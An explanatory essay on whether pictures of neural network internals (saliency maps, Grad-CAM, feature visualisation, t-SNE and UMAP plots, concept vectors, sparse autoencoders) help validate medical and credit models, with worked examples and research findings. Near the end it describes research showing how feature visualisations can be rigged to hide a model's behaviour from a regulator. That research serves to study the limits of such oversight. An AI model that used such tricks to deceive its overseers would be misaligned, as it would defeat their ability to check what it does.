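# Does visualising the inside of a neural network help to validate it and to account for its decisions? Evidence from medicine and finance

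## Explaining a model and validating it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an X-ray or a loan application, into an output, such as the probability of a disease or of a default. Engineers give it many examples with known answers rather than writing its rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to those answers. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) compared eight networks on chest X-rays. One of them, RAD-DINO, has about 87 million weights. A radiologist who read through them would learn nothing about why one patient's scan came out as abnormal.

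Hospitals and banks that use neural networks want an explanation of why the model gave an output or how it works in general. They also want validation, which is evidence that the model performs acceptably for its intended use, on the kinds of data and people it will be applied to. A picture of the inside of the network is a kind of explanation, but people often offer it as a reason to trust the model, which is closer to a claim about validation.

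### Inside the network

The basic part of a network is a unit. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function replaces negative sums with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation for that input. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels of the X-ray as input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last one produces the output. The pattern of activations in a layer is the network's internal representation of the X-ray at that layer. A common way of summarising RAD-DINO's final layer gives a list of 768 numbers per image.

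Researchers can check what information a layer's activations contain by training a probe, a small classifier that gets only those activations as its input. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, did this with MedCLIP, a model that learned from chest X-rays and medical text. They froze the part of the model that reads images, attached 17 probes at successive depths and trained each to detect disease. On an American collection of X-rays, the probes' confidence about collapsed lungs stayed low through the first 13 blocks of layers and then rose, mostly on X-rays that showed a collapse. On a Spanish collection, where only 0.4% of the X-rays showed one, confidence jumped as early as the third block.

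A successful probe shows that a network encodes a piece of information, but not that its output relies on that information. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the example of a résumé-screening model that may represent an applicant's gender internally, whether or not that information affects its score. To establish reliance, one has to determine whether the score would change if the gender changed.

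### Reading the inside, or querying from outside

Some explanation methods use a network's activations, gradients or weights. (A gradient measures how much the output would shift after a tiny change to a pixel or an activation.) Other methods vary the input and record the output without looking inside the model. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) call the first kind "model-specific" and the second "model-agnostic" in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of over 100 studies of models for tissue slides.

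LIME is an outside method that makes many altered copies of one input, collects the model's outputs for them, and fits a much simpler model that imitates the original near that input. SHAP divides up the difference between the output for one person and a reference output, usually an average. Each input's share is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. If a credit model predicts a 10% risk of default on average and 25% for one applicant, SHAP might assign 9 percentage points of the difference to missed payments, 8 to low income and minus 2 to a long spell in the same job. Some SHAP software uses the model's structure to speed up the calculation, but the quantity it estimates depends only on inputs and outputs.

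The two kinds of method can produce pictures that look the same. One can make a heatmap of an X-ray from gradients, or by covering one patch at a time and noting how far the output falls. Covering patches needs no access to the weights, so a hospital can do it with a vendor's closed product. However, Innani and colleagues point out that some methods of this type need thousands of runs for a single slide, and that a blanked-out patch looks unlike any tissue the model has processed. Outside methods also cannot show the intermediate steps, such as a unit deep in the network that responds to medical tubes, and the case for model-internal visualisation rests largely on being able to see these steps.

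### Four tasks

People want explanations for different reasons. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods, distinguishes between developers, who inspect the data or the model's structure, specialists, who ask whether a prediction fits what the field knows, and affected people, who ask why something happened and what could change it. A plausible explanation can still fail to give the person who receives it what they need. Evidence about visualisations is easier to judge when four tasks are kept separate.

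| Task | Who does it | Question the evidence must answer | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developer | Do people who have the picture find real faults that they would otherwise miss, or find later? | A fault that a further test confirms, without too many false alarms |
| Validating | A validator independent of the developer; a regulator may review the result | How often is the model right in its intended use, overall and in each group that matters? | Measured performance on new data that meets a standard set beforehand |
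| Explaining one decision | Clinician or loan officer | Does the account reflect what the model in fact computed for this case, and does the user decide better with it? | A faithful account, and a user who follows good advice and rejects bad advice |
| Justifying a decision to someone entitled to an answer | The hospital or bank, answering to a patient, applicant, regulator or court | Can the other side get true reasons, check them and have an error put right? | Reasons that hold up under questioning, and a working route to correction |

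A validator's independence matters because developers have a stake in the result. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes challengers with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a bank's model changed.

### What validation involves

Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, use a definition from medical statistics in which a validated model works satisfactorily for patients other than those whose data were used to build it. Internal validation tests the model on the same population that supplied the development data. It mainly detects overfitting, where a model has fitted quirks of its training examples. External validation tests the model on data from places or times that its developers did not use. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated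 prediction model*, argue that a model should be tested in many locations and over time, because one good external result does not make it "externally valid".

Machine-learning engineers use the same word for something else, namely tuning a model's settings during development. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, read 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images. In 118 of them "validation" meant tuning alone, in 74 it meant testing alone, and in 9 it meant both. A hospital buyer who reads that a model has been through validation may therefore be looking at a model that nobody has tested on fresh patients. (The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for device makers in the United States, asks them to avoid the tuning sense.)

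Models can perform much worse on data from outside the source they were developed on. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025), a review of models for intensive care, found that only a third of the studies validated their models externally. A common score for such models is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Where studies allowed a direct comparison, the AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on outside patients.

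A good AUROC also does not show whether patients end up better off. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026), another review, makes this criticism of the field in general, and Mansmann and Ön give an example of how large a trial would have to be to find out. PHREND, which is already certified as a medical device, is German software that predicts which drug a person with multiple sclerosis should switch to. To show that it raises treatment success from 65% to 70% within two years, a trial would need 1,380 patients in each group.

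### An invented example: the chest drain

This case is invented, though some real models are similar. A hospital wants a model that detects collapsed lungs (pneumothorax), where air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray.

Of 1,000 test patients with a collapsed lung, 800 already have a drain. The model finds 95% of those 800 patients and 50% of the other 200. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it detects, is

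0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.86

So the model finds 860 people and misses 140. Of those 140, 100 have not yet been treated with a drain. The model would be most useful for these 100 patients.

The overall score of 86% does not show this, because a model that found 86% of the patients in each group would have the same score. The score also depends on where the model is tested. In an emergency department where only 20% of patients with a collapse have a drain so far, the same model, with the same detection rate in each group, would find 59% of all patients with a collapse.

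The probable cause is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't what the model is supposed to detect. Suppose a developer makes a saliency map, an overlay that shows which parts of the X-ray most affected the output, and it highlights the drain in patient after patient. The map is useful because it suggests sorting the test patients by whether they have a drain, which perhaps nobody had thought to record. But it doesn't show how many patients the model misses. It could highlight the drain just as brightly if the model detected the condition in 90% of affected patients without a drain. To measure the actual rate, someone has to label the X-rays for drains and count the missed patients in each group, and the smaller group has to include enough patients. With 200 patients, the 95% margin of error around a rate of 50% is about 7 percentage points. With 20, it is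 about 22.

The closest real case is in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). Their network had an AUROC of 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. About 80% of the cases had a drain. A radiologist found the fault by reviewing the model's errors, rather than from a heatmap, and noticing how many of the missed patients had no drain.

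The same team then tried an automatic search that used the network's internals without visualising them. They grouped the X-rays showing a collapsed lung by the similarity of their internal representations and looked for groups with many errors. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, which would have given an analyst a strong hint that the network did worse on patients without drains. On a set of bone X-rays, the method barely separated images with metal hardware from the rest (29% against 26%). *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports more success with such searches, which exposed performance gaps that sorting patients by their recorded data often missed.

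How much harm the drain shortcut does varies a great deal between models:

- Li and colleagues tested small collapses. With the networks frozen and only a final layer trained, the best model found 96.7% of the cases with a chest tube. Without a tube, every model was at the level of guessing. Further training of the whole network brought one of them up to 72%.
- Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap in MedCLIP, with an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Some of their drain labels were wrong, though. Three of the five images that they checked by eye had a drain despite a "no drain" label.
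- Fel and colleagues built a training set in which every collapse came with a drain, and had a language model label the network's internal features. Several labels described chest drains. What measured the damage was a test on four groups of patients, with and without a collapse and with and without a drain: accuracy in the worst group was 33.3%, against 56.0% after training on balanced data. Each group had only 25 patients, so these figures are rough.

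In all three cases, a developer who saw a highlighted drain, or a feature labelled "chest drain", would have had good reason to be suspicious. But only the subgroup results show whether a model has an AUROC gap of 0.028 or is useless when there is no drain.

### When the picture and the test disagree

Suppose the developers of the invented model retrain it on patients without drains. The saliency map now highlights the edge of the lung, where a radiologist would look for a collapse. A doctor who looks through twenty of these maps would probably approve. Although the map highlights the right area, the new model finds only 60% of the patients in either group, because it often confuses the line of a collapsed lung with a similar-looking fold of skin.

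A model can also perform well without a usable picture. A vendor might sell a closed model, or one whose maps spread over the whole chest and mean nothing to anyone. In tests at several hospitals, it detects 90% of patients with a drain and 88% of those without. The lack of a usable picture is no reason to doubt those counts, but it makes it harder to guess what might break the model next, such as a change of scanner, and so which test to run. Experts differ on how much weight to give explainability. Innani and colleagues think explanations contribute strongly to trust, but they cite a panel of 37 experts that called performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers and explainability only recommended.

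There is a worse variant, in which a model tests well and its explanation looks medically wrong. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, built one on purpose. They simulated hospital patients, so that they knew the true causes of kidney disease, and trained a model (based on decision trees, not a neural network) to predict it. On 100,000 fresh simulated patients it had an AUROC of 0.80, and its stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies. Then they drew a SHAP plot:

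- Smoking, a true cause, came out as the least important input. It acted through high blood pressure, which the model already had as an input.
- Higher age appeared to lower the risk, although in the simulation it raised it. Age and kidney disease each made admission to hospital more likely, and among people already in hospital this reversed the relationship.
- A prescription for insulin was the strongest predictor, although insulin caused no kidney disease. It stood in for diabetes, which was not among the inputs.

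The plot correctly describes patterns in the data, and there is no error in the model or, as far as one can tell, in SHAP. But a doctor who judged the model by whether the plot made medical sense might reject one that works in hospitals of this kind, and a patient who took the plot as advice might stop taking insulin. Carriero and colleagues argue that models that are transparent by design have the same problem, because they also learn correlations. If so, even a perfectly faithful picture of a neural network's internals would have it too.

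### Answering for a decision

Suppose the first version of the invented model misses a patient without a drain, the hospital sends the patient home, and the patient later asks for an explanation. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to justify such a decision, have it checked and answer for errors. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

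In medicine, the patient is usually not the forum to which actors must answer. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, treat developers and clinicians as the actors, hospitals' governing bodies and public authorities as the forum, and patients as the people who entrust their care to others. They regard explainability as one tool for accountability, not a complete solution. A saliency map can form part of an explanation, but it cannot show who approved the system's purchase or give anyone the power to order a remedy.

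Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, give explanation a larger role. They compare an "Oracle", which gives answers without reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which gives reasons, and argue that explainability is crucial for dividing legal responsibility and discouraging defensive medicine. Both papers rely on conceptual and legal arguments, and neither measures what happens when patients or courts receive an explanation. Their positions are partly compatible, because an explanation could matter a lot for deciding whether the doctor or the manufacturer was at fault and still not be enough to settle the complaint.

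For the patient sent home, a faithful map might show that nothing on the X-ray raised the model's score much. That would explain the output, but the hospital would still have to say why it relied on a model that finds half of the patients in this position, whether anyone had run the subgroup test before the hospital bought it, and who saw the result. A bank faces similar questions from an applicant it refused. An accurate list of the inputs that lowered the score is a start, but the applicant may also want to know whether the bank had the right income on file and who can reverse the decision.

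## How the inside of a network is turned into pictures

Most pictures of a network's inside come from one of five methods. Saliency maps colour the parts of an input that most affected the output. Feature visualisation computes an artificial image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Scatter plots place patients close together if the network represents them similarly. Concept vectors measure how an output responds to an idea, such as "chest drain", that the user defines with examples. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a representation as a short list of features that researchers hope to be able to name.

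A single layer of an image network can hold 100,000 activations for one X-ray, so all of these methods discard most of the data. What they discard considerably affects what a doctor or validator can conclude from the picture.

### Saliency maps from pixel gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate their saliency map with a model that hardly needs one, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values I₁ to Iₙ:

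S = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ + b

The size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. The score of a deep network isn't a weighted sum, but close to one particular image it behaves roughly like one, and the weights of that approximation are the gradients of the score with respect to the pixels:

wᵢ = ∂S/∂Iᵢ

The map shows the absolute value of wᵢ at each pixel. For a colour image, it shows the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. The calculation is very quick because it needs only one pass back through the network.

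The viewer sees a speckled version of the image, in which the bright pixels are those where a tiny change would affect the score most. The map leaves out the sign of the effect, so a pixel that would raise the score if it got brighter looks the same as one that would lower it. Pixel maps can also look alike for different answers. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows that for a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation, a popular refinement of the pixel map, gives almost the same picture for "cat" as for "dog".

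### Grad-CAM, with a calculation by hand

Grad-CAM moves the calculation from the pixels to a layer deep inside the network. It is meant for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and filters in later layers respond to more complex patterns such as parts of objects. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because the layers after it usually lose information about position.

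For one image and one diagnosis, the steps are:

1. Run the image through the network and store the activation maps A¹, A² and so on.
2. Compute the gradient of the diagnosis score y with respect to every cell of every map.
3. Average the gradients within each map. With Z cells in a map, its weight is αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the results cell by cell, and replace negative sums with zero: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
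5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

In a simple example, a layer has two maps of four cells each. The first map has a weight of 0.5 and responds to a chest drain. The second has a weight of −0.25 and responds to lung markings that reach the chest wall, which are evidence against a collapsed lung.

| Cell | First map | Second map | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM map | Map with the weights negated |
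|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 8 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The finished Grad-CAM map is coloured on the left and blank on the right. The blank cells held evidence against the diagnosis, but they look the same as cells where the network found nothing. The positive cells add up to 3 and the negative ones to −3, so there was as much evidence against the diagnosis as for it. In a network that averages its last maps and takes a weighted sum of the averages, these two maps together would not change the score, but the doctor would still see the drain highlighted.

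Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want the regions that raise the score, and in photographs the negative regions probably belong to other objects. That reasoning suits a photograph of a cat next to a dog better than a yes-or-no diagnosis, where a negative region may be the sign that a radiologist would weigh against the drain. A later version of their paper also describes the map in the last column of the table, made by negating the weights before adding. It highlights the regions whose removal would make the network more confident. A display could show both maps side by side.

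The averaging in step 3 loses information too. If the four gradients in a map are 1, 1, −1 and −1, the map's weight is zero and it contributes nothing to the picture, although the score is sensitive to every cell in it.

Several choices change what the viewer sees:

- **The layer.** Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps got progressively worse as they moved to earlier layers, whose units respond to small local patterns.
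- **The enlargement.** In two of the networks they used, the grid has 14 × 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. Smooth interpolation hides the blocks, so the map looks more precise than it is. For finer detail, one can multiply it by the guided-backpropagation map, a combination called Guided Grad-CAM.
- **The colour scale.** Software commonly stretches each map so that its largest value gets the strongest colour. If every number in the Grad-CAM column were a hundred times smaller, the picture would be identical. A vivid red patch therefore doesn't mean a high score, and one can't compare the colours of two patients.
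- **The variant.** Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *Grad-CAM++*, build the weights from positive derivatives only. If all the gradients in the second map were negative, it would get a weight of zero, and even the negated version would have nothing to show.

### Feature visualisation

A saliency map needs a particular patient, whereas feature visualisation describes part of the model without one. It works like training with the roles exchanged. In training, the images stay fixed and the software adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the software adjusts the image. It starts from random noise, computes how the activation of the chosen unit would change with each pixel, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, credits Erhan, Bengio and others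 with the basic idea. One common form looks for the image x that maximises

a(x) − λ‖x‖²

where a(x) is the unit's activation, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ is a number that the user sets. The second term is a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the image within reasonable bounds. Suppose that an image has only two pixels and the unit computes a = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Without the penalty, the best image is infinitely bright. With λ = 0.5 it is (3, 4), and with λ = 1 it is (1.5, 2).

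In this toy case the penalty changes only the brightness, but in a real network the choice of regulariser changes what appears in the picture, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in *Feature Visualization*. Optimisation without a regulariser mostly produces noise and fine repeating patterns, which activate the unit strongly but don't occur in real images. Blurring the image at every step suppresses the noise, but also genuine edges. Randomly shifting, rotating or scaling the image between steps also helps. Adding a second model that has learned what real images look like gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts came from the network under study. For an X-ray network, the second model might draw ribs and a heart around almost any pattern.

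The picture also depends on the target, which can be one unit at one position, a whole activation map, a layer, or the score for a class. Simonyan and colleagues use the raw class score instead of the probability, because an image can reach a high probability for one class merely by having low scores for all the others.

A single optimised image can also mislead by showing only part of what activates a unit. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When they generated several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element was the texture of fur. One of the real photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. A developer who has a single image of a "tube" unit in a chest X-ray model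 should therefore check which real X-rays activate it, and how strongly, because the image alone doesn't show this.

The artificial image may also have nothing to do with what the unit normally does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which they could change these images almost at will while barely affecting accuracy on real photographs.

### Scatter plots of internal representations

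To get an overview of a thousand patients, developers often reduce the network's internal representation of each patient, such as the 768 numbers from RAD-DINO's final layer, to two coordinates. The software plots each patient as a dot and is designed to place patients with similar representations near each other. Saliency maps and feature visualisations don't provide this kind of overview.

t-SNE, from van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, first turns distances between representations into probabilities. For patients i and j with representations xᵢ and xⱼ,

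pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

This is the probability that patient i would pick patient j as a neighbour, if near patients were much more likely picks than far ones. The software averages the two directions and divides by the number of patients n, so pᵢⱼ = (pⱼ|ᵢ + pᵢ|ⱼ) / 2n. It then computes a similar quantity from the positions y on the page:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

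Finally, it moves the dots around to make the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities as small as it can:

C = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The method penalises placing similar patients far apart much more than placing dissimilar patients close together. The plot therefore shows a patient's near neighbours fairly reliably, but distances between groups much less so. Some distortion is unavoidable. Van der Maaten and Hinton point out that in ten dimensions, eleven points can all be equally far from each other. A flat page allows at most three such points, so a plot of eleven equally different patients has to make some of them look more alike than others.

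UMAP, a more recent method, works with links between neighbours. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, give the link from patient i to a near neighbour j the strength

wᵢⱼ = exp(−max(0, d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where d is the distance between the two representations and ρᵢ is the distance from patient i to the nearest other patient. If the link has strength 0.6 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, the combined strength μ is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. The software computes a matching strength ν from the positions on the page and minimises the sum, over all pairs of patients, of

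μ log(μ/ν) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − ν))

The first term pulls similar patients together and the second pushes dissimilar ones apart. Subtracting ρᵢ gives every patient a full-strength link to the nearest other patient, however far away that patient is. Someone whose X-ray is unlike any other in the hospital can therefore appear right beside a group, so the plot can hide unusual cases.

Both methods have a setting for how many neighbours count. In t-SNE it is the perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, which determines σᵢ. In UMAP it is the number of neighbours. When McInnes and colleagues set this number low and ran UMAP on points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, the picture showed structure even though the data contained no groups. They compare this to people finding constellations among the stars, and they advise care with small, noisy samples. They consider a further setting, the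 minimum distance between dots, essentially aesthetic. The layout also varies from run to run, and its axes have no meaning. When the axes must have a meaning, they recommend an older linear method such as principal component analysis, whose axes are the directions in which the data vary most.

The analyst usually colours the dots after plotting them. If one of two hospitals supplied most of the sick patients, the same dots can look cleanly separated into sick and healthy patients when coloured by diagnosis, and into the two hospitals when coloured by scanner. Neither plot shows the model's output.

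### Concept vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method that lets the user choose which concept to look for. The user supplies a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images. For a chest X-ray model, a developer could collect X-rays that show a drain. In some of the paper's tests, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough.

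The software runs both sets through the network, records the activations f(x) in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. This classifier is the same kind of probe that Pedersen and colleagues attached to MedCLIP. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and moving the activations along it makes them more like those of the drain images.

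So far this is only about what the layer encodes. TCAV then computes how the score h for a class would react to a very small step along v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

With two units, a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (2, −1), this gives 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. A little more "drain" would raise the score for this X-ray. For another X-ray with a gradient of (1, −1), the result is −0.2, and a little more "drain" would lower it. The TCAV score is the share of X-rays in the class for which S(x) is positive:

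TCAV score = (number of X-rays in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of X-rays in the class)

The viewer sees a bar for each concept, and its height is the share of X-rays with a positive value for that concept. If 70 of 100 X-rays showing a collapsed lung have a positive value, the height is 0.7, even if the 70 positive values are tiny and the 30 negative ones are large.

Any two sets of images, even random ones, produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with fresh random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in one layer of an image network. But the test doesn't show whether a vector stands for what its label says. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because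 of the suits and ties in the example photographs. Patients with chest drains are often too ill to leave their beds and are X-rayed with portable machines, so a "drain" vector could easily partly represent the machine. Using bedside X-rays without a drain as the comparison set can reduce this problem, because the type of machine then no longer separates the two sets.

The score also depends on the layer. In their experiments, the classifiers recognised colours well at every depth, and objects and people better in later layers. A low score in an early layer may therefore mean only that the concept hasn't formed yet. The bars also cover only the concepts that someone chose to test.

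Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a network that grades eye damage from diabetes on a scale from 0 to 4. One retinal sign scored high for grade 1 although it is typical of a higher grade, and the network often assigned grade 2 to grade 1 eyes. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the sign less weight. TCAV cannot make that change, but it gave her something specific to object to.

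### Sparse autoencoders

Concept vectors can be used to find only what the user has already thought of, and single units often respond to a mixture of things, such as animal faces and car bodies. Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid both problems. They are based on the idea that a network encodes many more features than it has units, each as a direction in the space of activations, and that only a few of these features are present in any one image.

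A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that someone trains on the activations x of the first. It turns x into a long list of feature values f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Each dⱼ is the direction that belongs to feature j. In the classic version, training minimises the sum of two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

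The reconstruction term measures how much of the original activations is lost. The sparsity term adds a penalty proportional to the value of each active feature. If x = (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), x can be rebuilt exactly with values of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, or with a value of 5 on the third alone. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity term is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. The sparsity term also lowers that feature's value from 5 to 4.95, so the reconstruction is no longer exact.

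Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, avoid that side effect. They directly limit the average number of active features per image across a batch, and minimise only the reconstruction error. For one of their networks, the autoencoder they preferred had 8,192 features for a representation of 1,536 numbers. At its most detailed level, about 160 of those features (2%) were active per image.

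Training produces features without names. To name each one, Wesp and colleagues took the 20 images that activated it most, picked the five that differed most from one another, and had a vision-language model write a description from these and from recorded facts such as the type of scan and the patient's sex. The viewer sees a list like "chest drain: 6.0, enlarged heart: 2.1" for one patient, often with a gallery of typical images for each feature. The name is a guess based on the strongest cases. A feature that responds strongly to drains may also respond weakly to feeding tubes or cables, and the gallery wouldn't show this.

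The list also leaves out whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which is the difference x − x̂. A small difference does not guarantee that the features are meaningful, because Wesp and colleagues got fairly good reconstructions even from a network with random, untrained weights.

The chosen number of features changes the picture most. With a few hundred, the autoencoder might have one feature for all tubes. With several thousand, it might separate drains from feeding tubes, or drains on the left from drains on the right. It is hard to say which description of the network is correct. Wesp and colleagues compared 32 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity for each network they studied. The settings that made features easiest to interpret were often not the ones that preserved the most useful information.

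### Displaying a feature and intervening on it

The five methods differ in how much of the model they describe, and in whether they concern encoding or reliance.

| Method | What it describes | Encoding or reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients and Grad-CAM | One decision | Reliance, but only as the response to very small changes |
| Feature visualisation | One unit or one class, for inputs in general | Encoding; for a class score, a pattern that raises the output |
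| t-SNE and UMAP | One layer, for the patients in the plot | Encoding |
| TCAV | All the inputs of one class | Encoding in the concept vector, reliance on very small changes in the score |
| Sparse autoencoder | One layer in general, through its features; one input, through the list of active features | Encoding |

To display a feature, the software runs the network as usual, records some numbers and draws them. To intervene on it, the software changes the feature in the middle of a run and lets the later layers work with the changed value. The difference in output is

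Δ = h(x) − h(x − fⱼdⱼ)

where x is the original pattern of activations, fⱼdⱼ is the part of it that belongs to feature j, and h is everything the network does after this layer.

In the invented hospital, suppose that an X-ray gets a score of 0.90 for a collapsed lung and that the feature "chest drain" has a value of 6. A good model might well encode the drain, since it is really there in the X-ray, so the display looks suspicious but doesn't show whether the score relied on the drain. To test this, the developer subtracts the feature and continues the run. If the score falls to 0.35, the output relied heavily on the feature for this patient. If it falls only to 0.89, the network encoded the drain but made almost no use of it.

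Gradients are closer to an intervention than a plain display is. TCAV's S(x) is defined as the effect of adding a tiny amount of the concept, divided by that amount. Removing the whole concept can have a very different effect. For example, suppose a score rises with a feature's value z until it reaches 1 and then stays there, S = min(1, z). At z = 3 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would leave the feature dark, even though setting z to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0.

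One can also cover patches of the input image, as Zeiler and Fergus did in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Selvaraju and colleagues used such covering experiments as the reference for their own maps. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with the covering experiments was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. A correlation of 1 would mean that both methods put the parts of the image in the same order of importance, and 0 that the orders were unrelated. Even Guided Grad-CAM was therefore a poor substitute for covering the patches.

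Interventions on internal features can also mislead. A network may hold the same evidence twice. If the score is the larger of two features, one for the drain with a value of 5 and one for the edge of the lung with a value of 4, removing the drain lowers the score by only 1, although the drain alone would have produced the full score. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors that are far from being at right angles, so subtracting "chest drain" may also remove part of "feeding tube". Finally, the altered activations may form a pattern that no real X-ray would produce, which gives the later layers inputs unlike any from training. A developer can guard against some of this by subtracting a random direction of the same length and comparing the two effects, and by repeating the test on X-rays of patients who have no drain.

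## What theory says such pictures can prove

Any picture of a network leaves most of the network out, so different networks can produce the same picture. This is true of every summary, and it is a problem only when the networks differ in the respect the viewer cares about, such as whether the score depends on a chest drain. Several research groups have shown that this can happen, for different kinds of picture and under different assumptions.

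### Feature visualisations that fit more than one unit

Geirhos and colleagues made their misleading feature visualisations with a circuit of six simple units. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for a real photograph and 0 for an image from the visualisation software. This is easy, because the artificial images look nothing like photographs. Two intermediate units, the two maxima below, then feed a new unit A:

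A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

Here k is any number larger than the activations. With D = 3, F = 7 and k = 100, a photograph gives A = 0 + 7 = 7, and an artificial image with the same values gives A = 3 + 0 = 3. A detects feathers in photographs, but visualising it produces a picture of a doughnut. Making this change to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, a network that classifies photographs, lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

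They also found a way to manipulate visualisations without a classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so one can add a unit that stays at zero for all photographs and takes over only during visualisation. In one layer of another network, this made the visualisations of all 512 units look nearly identical and left accuracy unchanged.

Both tricks need someone with access to the weights and a reason to cheat. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a start-up that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator. But their theorem also covers networks that nobody has tampered with. It assumes a perfect visualisation, which shows the viewer the inputs that activate a unit most and least, along with both activations. The theorem is about whether the viewer can then predict the unit's activation for some other input.

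Take a unit with a single input x between 0 and 1, with its lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and its highest, 1, at x = 1. Two units that fit this description are

f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and g(x) = min(1, 2x)

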